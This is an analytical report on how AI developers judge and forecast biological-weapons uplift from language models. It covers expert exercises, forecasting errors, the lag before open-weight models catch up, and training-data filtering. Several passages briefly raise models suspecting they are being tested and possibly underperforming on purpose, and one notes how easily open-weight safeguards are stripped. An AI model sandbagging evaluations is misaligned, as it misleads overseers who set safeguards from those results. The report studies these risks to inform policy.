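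Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping Mythos 5.1 below CB-2:

- **Few new ideas.** The model was good at combining published work, but seldom produced anything reviewers considered novel, and kept returning to the same design however people prompted it.
- **Poor strategic judgment.** It built on whatever approach the user suggested, even a weak one. Its plans were too optimistic, and it overlooked how errors accumulate over a long project.
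- **Misreadings of the literature.** It almost never invented a citation, but sometimes misstated what a real paper had concluded.
- **Poor technical calibration.** It gave guesses as if they were firm figures, and produced plans that ignored limits on staff and laboratory space.

Some of these weaknesses protect against misuse more than others. Someone who knows the field can catch a misread paper or an unrealistic plan, and a well-resourced team probably includes such people. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Expertise helps less with the shortage of new ideas, because a good biologist who can recognise a bad idea may still be unable to supply a better one. Anthropic also found that better prompting and software partly remedied the other failures, while the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. The case that the model falls short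 of the CB-2 threshold therefore rests mostly on those gaps.

The experts used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the finished model. The company saw similar failures in the finished model, but acknowledges that the difference between the versions modestly reduces its confidence.

### Mythos 5.2

In November, Anthropic still classified Mythos 5.2 as below CB-2. The model's card, quoted at length in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes another 16-hour exercise, with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate people worked more than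 seven times as fast with Mythos 5.2.

No report in the exercises so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as exaggerating the novelty of minor changes to existing work. Experts did not expect the model's plans to work, but it had become much faster at producing them. That speed could still help a capable team, which might discard many bad plans to find a good one, provided it could recognise the good one.

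Other measures improved by less. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the new model scored 85.1% on a protein-design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards.

Testing may also be getting less reliable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. A developer that classes a model as below a threshold because of its weaknesses needs to know that those weaknesses are real, though nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 deliberately did badly on the biology tests.

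### How firm are the judgments?

The public evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, but it comes from very few people. Only three chemists took part, and their ratings ranged from 0 to the level of a knowledgeable specialist, so replacing one of them could have changed the overall result considerably. Expert exercises are also slow, which will become a bigger problem if developers release models more often. Anthropic argues that automated tests cannot replace experts because the tests miss the difficulties of real research, which is a good reason to use experts and an equally good reason to use more of them.

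Anthropic may also have given the model too little time and too few tokens to show its full ability. On the RNA problem, people had up to three hours, while the model had two hours of computer use and a million tokens. A million output tokens cost $40 at Anthropic's price for Mythos 5.2, and a specialist's time would cost several times as much. In a second version of the test, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded attempts by an older model to learn from. It improved on every measure, though the examples may account for much of that gain. A higher score would probably not have changed the CB-2 decision, since the model had already done very well on this test and Anthropic gave more weight to other evidence.

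A more serious problem is that Anthropic disclosed no independent verdict on whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-2, though it did disclose METR's findings on how far the model could automate AI research. Frontier Design Group ran one exercise that independent experts graded, but that is less than a review of the whole case. Anthropic says it consults outside evaluators and takes their findings into account. But the decision depends heavily on expert impressions, and some of the material is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders have no good way to check it. An independent reviewer could examine the confidential evidence and publish only a conclusion. SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

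Help Net Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested Mythos 5.2 before release. That is a wider group, though testing a model is different from judging whether it has crossed CB-2. OpenAI published SecureBio's results for Astra, but it too made the final decision itself.

### Warning levels and statistical tests

It is easier for a developer to wrongly conclude that a model is below the CB-2 threshold than that it has crossed it. A developer needs evidence about an entire weapons project to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, and nobody can ethically test such a project from beginning to end. But a single stage at which the model is still weak is enough to conclude that it hasn't. An honest developer could therefore keep finding its models below the threshold while the number of weak stages fell from six to one.

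Critics have proposed warning levels between the thresholds to deal with this. Each level would be tied to a measurement, such as how long a team takes to finish a task or how often a person has to correct the model, and reaching it would trigger specific safeguards. For example, a company might announce in advance that it would add protections if graders estimated that a model had saved a team more than ten working days. Mythos 5.2 would have triggered this rule, but Opus 5.5 would not have. Ten days is arbitrary, but a company that chose it before the test could not adjust it after seeing the result. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 but asks what result would have changed it.

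Anthropic already takes intermediate steps. It gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5, even though it had placed all three below CB-2. But it has not committed, before testing, to when it will take such steps. Google's framework is closer to the critics' proposal because it includes alert thresholds below the dangerous level. In August 2025, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached one of these thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it released the model with extra precautions while it investigated further.

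Amazon has tried to replace some of this judgment with a statistical test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Amazon researchers and specialists in these weapons, defines in advance who counts as a non-expert, which attacks are in scope and how to decide whether a model has helped. For biology, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject. They planned an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and experts who did not know which plans involved the model scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

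The study measures help with writing a new plan separately from help with improving an existing one. For new plans, it compares people who had the model from the start with people who had only public tools. For existing plans, it gives people who worked without the model on the first day access to it on the second. Nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so some of any improvement might come from having another day.

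Experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as those of a teacher with a PhD. But the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not biological ones. It could have missed a moderate effect in biology because it divided its participants among four subjects and three groups.

This kind of statistical rule works in the opposite direction from the precaution that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their lower thresholds. In the invented trial above, where the interval ran from −2 to 26 points, a company that waits for confirmed uplift would add no safeguards, while a company that acts unless it can rule out the threshold would add them. Small studies produce wide intervals, so the choice of rule will often matter more than the result. Amazon used its findings when deciding on safeguards and release.

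Comparing companies is even harder. Meta, Google and Amazon have each published a framework that links model releases to risk thresholds, but developers define and test those thresholds differently. The Amazon study cites a review of developers' model reports, none of which fully met a common standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations.

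## When do forecasters expect the next steps, and how accurate have they been?

OpenAI and Anthropic rate models they have already built, so anyone preparing for later models has to rely on forecasts. Enough time has passed to check some early forecasts. Models matched top virologists on a written test years earlier than biologists and skilled forecasters expected, but they helped novices in the laboratory much less than expected.

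### How much risk would better models add?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Everyone estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again for 13 hypothetical cases in which models had reached a particular capability by early 2026.

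The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% in several of the imagined cases, including one in which a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The institute describes the generalists' results as similar. If the annual risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower figure and 14% at the higher.

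*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a comparable estimate for lone attackers only. If AI enabled another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This increase corresponds to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the total depends heavily on how many people a successful attack would kill. Six subject specialists and five skilled forecasters reviewed the analysis and arrived at similar medians, but all were very uncertain.

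The 1.5% estimate probably reflects respondents' surprise at the pace of AI progress as well as the effect of the capability itself. Most respondents thought models were years away from matching the virologists. Someone asked to imagine this happening in early 2026 may conclude that AI is advancing much faster than they had thought, and raise their estimate because of everything else such progress would bring. The institute's figures therefore do not show that a high test score makes an epidemic five times as likely.

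The events that followed support this reading. Models did match the virologists, but when the institute surveyed a different group of specialists and forecasters later in 2025, their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. Some of them may not have known about the test result.

Experts in the first survey also estimated how much protective measures would help. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% with two measures in place. First, AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed and defend them against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Second, major economies would require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders.

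By these medians, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of what AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). But the estimate assumes that governments adopt both measures. It cannot show how likely they are to do so, or how much protection would remain if one developer released an equally capable open-weight model.

### Test scores arrived years early

After the survey, the institute worked with SecureBio to compare models with the virologists. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected a model to match the top team only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the forecast was more than five years too late.

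The date when models matched teams of top virologists depends on how strict the comparison is. In May 2026, Hindustan Times described models that scored 55% to 61% as on a par with such teams, whereas o3 had scored 43.8%. Even if only those later models count, the median forecast was more than four years too late.

Much of the error was about what models could already do. Most experts had expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had already matched the median individual virologist. The respondents could not have looked this up because the VCT's makers did not publish it until April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that models had probably also reached a second capability in the survey, strong answers to long written questions about biological threats. Running current models on a test before asking when future ones will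 pass it would easily avoid some of this error.

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, which draws on discussions with 21 experts in late 2025, describes language models as already performing at expert level in biology.

Extending the trend in scores has worked better so far. The best VCT score rose by about 9.9 points a year between April 2025 and September 2026. At that pace, it would have gone from GPT-6 Astra's 57.8% to about 59.8% by 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra was released. SecureBio measured the new model at about 61%. This is a weak test, because it covers only 75 days and a gain of about three points. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored lower than earlier models on molecular biology and on highly specialised knowledge.

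### Laboratory success fell short

In the institute's second study, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without models. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks were:

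| | Internet alone | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated the novices, perhaps forgetting how hard the work had once been for them. Their forecast for people without models was about 23 points too high, which accounts for two-thirds of their 35-point error for people with models. Across all respondents, most of the error came from overestimating how much the models would help. They expected models to add 15 points, but in the trial the group with models did 1.4 points worse than the group without them.

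The superforecasters came closest, but they still predicted a 16% success rate for people with models, which was too high for chance to be a likely explanation of the error. At that rate, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes in less than one in 200 trials. Parry and colleagues warn against concluding from one noisy result that forecasting skill is more useful than knowledge of the subject.

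Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the results and again estimated the risk of an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Respondents disagreed widely around these medians. Before the results, a quarter of them gave a risk of 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Their estimates were much closer together in the second round, but by then they had seen one another's forecasts, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

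Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a future trial would change the risk estimates. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. These answers roughly fit a baseline of 0.2% plus 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of success, so about two-thirds of the risk at a 5% success rate does not depend on how well novices perform with models. This is plausible because the survey counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, and trained attackers and state programmes would also contribute.

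### What would a repeat of the trial find?

Respondents expected only slow improvement. Their median forecast was that 7% of the novices with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it repeated the trial in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

The close agreement about 2026 doesn't imply precision, because results from a group of 77 people would vary a good deal by chance. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, between three and eight people (3.9% to 10.4%) would succeed in about four out of five repeats.

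Both forecasts may also be too low. Respondents made them before Rodriguez and colleagues found that wrong advice from the models, as well as a lack of practical skill, had held novices back. With the right advice, about 25 people in the model group might have completed the DNA task, instead of 12. Four of those 12 also completed the other two core tasks. If a third of the 25 had done the same, about eight of the group's 77 people, or 11%, would have completed all three.

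Better advice on one task might therefore be enough to reach the success rate respondents expected for 2030. This calculation is generous, because 25 is probably too high and the additional people might be less skilled at lab work than the original 12. Still, the models' advice on that task has already improved, so 7% looks low for a trial with 2026 models.

### What the errors mean for planning

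The two errors may be connected. By the time of the second survey, models had outscored virologists on the VCT, and respondents who knew this might have expected a similar jump in the laboratory. But only one forecast of each kind has been checked, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

A government that relied on the first survey might have planned to have safeguards ready by 2030, five years after the capability arrived. Officials can avoid this by tying preparations to measured results instead of the dates experts predict, but they would need to set the trigger well below the level that worries them. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached the median virologist's score, and o3 matched the top team by April 2025, so even a trigger at the median score would have given less than a year's warning.

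Overestimating the risk can also do harm. Officials who expected more than a quarter of novices to succeed might have imposed heavy restrictions on useful biology, then lost credibility when the trial found no such effect. The result suggests there is more time to prepare than test scores imply, but not how much more, because it applies only to models from mid-2025.

Planners should account for the two errors separately rather than assume they cancel out. Rising test scores are a good reason to begin preparations that take a long time and do little harm if they prove unnecessary. Measures that would seriously burden legitimate research need stronger evidence that people can use the information the models provide.

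### Was Amodei right in 2023?

In July 2023, Amodei told the US Senate that there was a substantial risk that models without guardrails would, within two to three years, fill in all the steps that earlier models got wrong. That period ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Whether he was right depends on what counts as filling in the steps:

| What would count as a hit | Relevant evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
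| Developers can no longer rule out that a model gives people with basic training significant help with known weapons | Anthropic reached this point in May 2025, and OpenAI in July 2025 | Hit |
| A model gives reliable information at every step | AISI found in December 2025 that models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria, but the models in the Active Site trial often gave wrong advice | Partial hit |
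| People with a model complete a realistic substitute for the whole project far more often than people without one | Novices with mid-2025 models did no better than those without in the Active Site trial, which covered only part of such a project | Not shown |

The weakest test provides little evidence because Anthropic, which Amodei runs, was one of the two companies that made the decision, and both acted as a precaution. The strictest test requires more than Amodei claimed, since someone can get every missing piece of information from a model and still fail at the lab work.

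The middle row is closest to Amodei's actual words. Besides AISI's finding, two RAND scientists showed in December 2025 that commercially available models could help with the hardest stage of assembling one virus's genetic material, as Hindustan Times reported. In January 2026, Amodei thought models were still approaching the point he had described, so by his own account the prediction had not quite come true after two and a half years.

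Amodei's forecast can't be scored precisely because "substantial risk" doesn't state a probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the event did not happen and "substantial risk" meant 20%, Amodei would score 0.04, which is very good. If it meant 60%, he would score 0.36, which is worse than always answering 50%.

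Amodei was roughly right about how quickly models would acquire the knowledge, and much closer than the median respondent to the 2025 survey. Nobody has shown that this knowledge lets people with little training complete the work.

### Dates for help with new weapons

Substantial help for experts developing new weapons is harder to forecast. One timeline from the second half of 2025 gave median dates of late 2025 for models giving novices substantial help with known weapons, late 2026 for giving experts substantial help with new ones, and early 2028 for being able to guide novices through new research.

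The forecaster based the date for experts on METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The forecaster reasoned that a model that could reliably do a full day's expert work would greatly help a research team. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours around April 2026. The horizon for an 80% success rate is usually about a quarter as long, so it would need two more doublings and reach eight hours around December 2026.

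OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still rates the model High in biology, below the company's Critical threshold for new threats. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.2, its November model, below its equivalent threshold.

The reasoning also assumes that skill at software carries over to biology, which is doubtful. A model may be able to write programs for eight hours and still be unable to come up with a good experiment. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, would suggest new threats in response to brief, open-ended prompts. They concluded, in a verdict Turner quotes, that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative or novel ways. Anthropic found a similar shortage of new ideas in Mythos 5.1. If that shortage is the main obstacle, longer time horizons alone will not remove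 it.

Outside opinion is less settled. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that the new OpenAI models probably don't deserve a Critical rating, but he isn't confident. He notes slight progress on the tests for that threshold and worries that models might deliberately do badly when they recognise a test.

A model could also reach Critical by doing the laboratory work itself. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, gave GPT-6.2 Astra a simulated project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, run the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying, so nobody can meaningfully forecast when a model will achieve it.

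Forecasts of test scores also need fixed test conditions. On 30 October, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on SecureBio's World Class Bio test from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). In the original test, Astra could search the web, but the models it was compared with could not. A forecast that Astra would score at least 60% would have looked right before the correction and wrong after it, though the model had not changed.

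### Why cybersecurity is a poor guide to biology

OpenAI's ratings rose much faster for cybersecurity than for biology. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and about seven months later, on 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical. It has treated its leading models as High in biology since 17 July 2025. At the same pace, a model would have reached Critical in biology in February 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra was still below that level 16 months after the first High rating in biology.

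In October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of Astra that refuses fewer biology questions and is meant for approved life-science organisations. Infobae reports that it has the same parameters as Astra, and that OpenAI rated it High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity.

The gap between cybersecurity and biology may be due as much to the rules for classifying models as to the models themselves. The seven months run from a precaution in February to a positive finding in September, and Astra's predecessors may have reached High earlier or later than OpenAI's first precaution. The steps also differ in size. To reach Critical in cybersecurity, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. In biology, a model reaches Critical if it can substantially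 help a human expert with a dangerous new threat.

Dangerous capabilities are much easier to test in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI's testers let Astra attack a well-protected browser, and it took control of the computer running the browser. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon, so a model's biology rating could stay at High long after the model had become more dangerous. The slower rise in biology ratings is therefore only weak evidence that biological capability is growing more slowly.

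There is probably also a real difference between programming and biology. A program works or fails within minutes, so developers can give a model a lot of practice with quick feedback, whereas a biological experiment may take days or weeks. Automated laboratories could narrow that difference by producing more results for models to learn from, although cells would still take days to grow.

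## How soon after the first model does the capability spread?

Forecasters usually try to predict when the first model will reach a capability. So far, that model has normally belonged to a company that runs it on its own computers and controls who uses it. People the company would turn away may have to wait until they can download an equally capable model. The access lag is the time between the first model reaching a capability and that capability becoming widely available without safeguards. Recent estimates of this lag range from three to ten months for general ability and for hacking, but there appears to be no published estimate for biology.

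### What a developer gives up by publishing a model

A company that hosts its own model can see how people use it, and can ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said it had banned and reported accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system its models run on.

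Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. They permanently lose the ability to monitor or restrict the model's use because people can copy it, share it and run it on private machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but this training offers little protection once users can change the parameters. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

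A test of a closed model gives some idea of how much difference safeguards make. SecureBio gave the same hazardous computer task to two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. The version with safeguards refused outright, while the version without them succeeded on the large majority of attempts, although its solution would be inconvenient to use in practice.

Tests of an open-weight model's safeguards therefore apply only to people who use the model as supplied. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

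### How far behind are open-weight models?

To estimate the lag, testers can take a new open-weight model and find out when a closed model first did about as well. Epoch AI does this with its general capabilities index, among other measures, and collects the results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI and CAISI have made their own comparisons:

| What the tests covered | Open-weight models | Estimated lag | Source |
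|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Leading models up to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 (estimate from October 2026) | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
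| Judging furniture assembly from photos | Models tested by September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The four-month average is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI also gives the average gap as 8 index points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. This may be partly because closed models improve in jumps, so an open-weight model can pass one and still be well short of the next. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between the 150.0 that GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier and the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Its margin of error, 148.4 to 159.3, includes both of those scores.

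Public tests may also make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's four-month estimate would give eight months, the upper end of the four-to-eight-month range in AISI's trends report. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On a public test of graduate-level science, the model scored 91.4%, close to Claude Mythos Preview's 92.9%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 41.7%, compared with 80.1% for Mythos Preview. But scores on the science test are already near the maximum, which would hide a gap even if no model had been trained on the questions.

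It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Clark (2026) concluded in *Import AI 465* that it was, based on AISI's figures for hacking. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.) But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag in general ability rose from three months to four, and its October estimate for hacking is near the top of AISI's range. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

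Moonshot's Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model, did not match the leading US models in the first tests. It scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Is there a figure for biology?

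AISI warns against applying its hacking estimates to other capabilities. SecureBio's dashboard could supply an estimate for biology, but its announcement doesn't say how long the lag is. The closest published finding comes from Guerra's team at RAND, which was studying biosecurity risks and found the open-weight models "quite comparable" to frontier models. Guerra does not give the difference in months.

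Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) could be used to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the first model to reach a given score. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, so if an open-weight model first reached 52% in November, the lag would be about seven months. This estimate would be imprecise because, at the recent pace of improvement, a four-month lag corresponds to 3.3 points and an eight-month lag to 6.6, and GPT-6 Astra's scores vary by more than either amount depending on the tester and scoring rules.

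Epoch AI's index of general ability offers another rough comparison. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 as its first model with stricter biological protections, scored 143.4. Two months later, the Chinese company Alibaba released an open-weight model, Qwen3, that scored 145.8. The margins of error overlap, so Qwen3 may not have been ahead. By April 2026, however, Kimi K2.6 led Opus 4 by eight points.

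If biological skill kept pace with general ability, people could download a model as capable as Opus 4 within a year, perhaps within months. But Opus 4 may be better at biology than its general score implies. SecureBio found that, on a molecular biology test, Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, though it refused more than half. Anthropic applied its protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, so an open-weight equivalent would not necessarily be dangerous.

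### What shortens or lengthens the lag

Publishing a model's weights does not immediately let everyone run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which even at one byte each would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a consumer graphics card. A group that can rent servers could use such a model as soon as it came out, while someone with only a home computer would have to wait for a smaller model with similar abilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware were a year or less behind the best models.

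Prices are falling as well. One long run in AISI's hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices matter most for work that takes many attempts, but they don't reduce the cost of a laboratory.

Developers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation may transfer some skills better than others, and The Decoder suggests it as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than the US models. If a closed model refuses hazardous biology questions, a developer who distills it will have fewer answers to those questions to train on. Distillation might therefore shorten the lag more for general science than for the most dangerous knowledge, though nobody has shown this for biology.

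Someone who stole a model's weights could have the capability almost as soon as the developer did, without waiting for anyone to build an equivalent. A government that stole them would probably keep them secret, so access might not spread widely. If a thief published them, the effect would be the same as an open release, except that the developer would have had no chance to prepare the model for it.

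Biological design tools are often available without delay because academic groups publish them openly from the start. NTI reports that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software, and that this protein-design tool is about ten times faster than its predecessor.

### Removing hazardous material from training data

A developer could publish a model and still withhold some knowledge by removing hazardous material from the data before training. Unlike refusal training, this does not depend on users leaving the model unmodified. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filtered models knew much less of the biology used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. Filtering took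 less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

The knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what other defences could withstand. That is still only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens in their original training, so the experiment does not show what a much larger retraining effort could achieve.

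The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limitation if a model contributes mainly by helping people apply public knowledge. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or together, withstood the strongest combination of attacks.

The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the unfiltered ones answered only about half the questions correctly on a test where guessing would get a quarter. A larger model might work out more of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed about 8% of all documents, because they chose to remove too much rather than too little. A developer who wanted a model to be useful to virologists would probably have to filter more narrowly.

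Filtering looks less secure in design tools trained on DNA and protein sequences. Wei (2025) and twelve co-authors built a set of tests, BioRiskEval, to measure how well it holds up in these tools against determined users. Scale AI, which took part, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it. One plausible reason is that related organisms share many patterns, so the remaining data still carries information about what the developer left out. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that language models may help less skilled users remove the safeguards on these tools.

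Even very good filtering would lengthen the access lag only if every leading open-weight developer adopted it. If one of them published an equally capable model without filtering, people who wanted the filtered-out knowledge would use that one.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already get. They say one more release changes little if the same information is online or an equally capable model is already available to download. Guerra also stresses that getting information from a model is a small step on a long path to an attack, although she wants safeguards at every stage.

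OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. To study the worst case, its researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible at biology. The resulting model fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold, and was at best slightly ahead of other open-weight models. This was good evidence that releasing gpt-oss-120b would add little risk at the time.

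Such comparisons become less reassuring each time they are repeated, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise a novice's chance of success by one percentage point, none looks dangerous alone, but together they raise it by ten points. Comparing every release with the same fixed baseline would show the total increase, but not which developer should have stopped.

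Open weights have substantial benefits. AISI notes that users can run a model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. A hospital, for example, could analyse patient records without sending them to an AI company. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but argued that open models also strengthen defence.

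The companies' best example comes from cybersecurity. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed ones had blocked them. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

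Papadatos's objection is stronger in biology. A programmer who uses an open-weight model to find a software flaw can sometimes fix it the same day. A biologist who uses one to design a vaccine still has to test it, manufacture it and get it to people. Open models could speed up the design, but most of the delay would come in the later stages.

Governments have limited control over who publishes model weights. A writer for Just Security wants the United States to test Chinese open-weight models and act against the companies that make them. Such measures could discourage American businesses from using the models, but they would not delete copies already downloaded. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models has not covered open ones so far, according to The Next Web.

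The main argument for caution is that releasing a model's weights is irreversible, while the evidence about the danger is incomplete. Suppose a model turns out, six months after release, to give novices serious help. If the model is hosted, the developer can withdraw it and end the public's exposure at six months, but if its weights are public and it remains useful for five years, the exposure lasts ten times as long. If a laboratory trial as slow as Active Site's began the day a new closed model came out, people might be able to download an equivalent before the results were known.

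## Why plan before the capability arrives?

Some protective measures take years to build, but an open-weight model may match a closed one within months. A government that starts building only after someone has proved the danger is therefore likely to finish after the capability has spread. Bengio (2023) made a general version of this argument to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, at the hearing where Amodei made his forecast. He wrote that if human-level AI arrived within about five years, scientists, regulators and international organisations would most likely need much longer than that to reduce the threats. The argument depends on how long particular measures would take, which he did not estimate.

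### The timing argument

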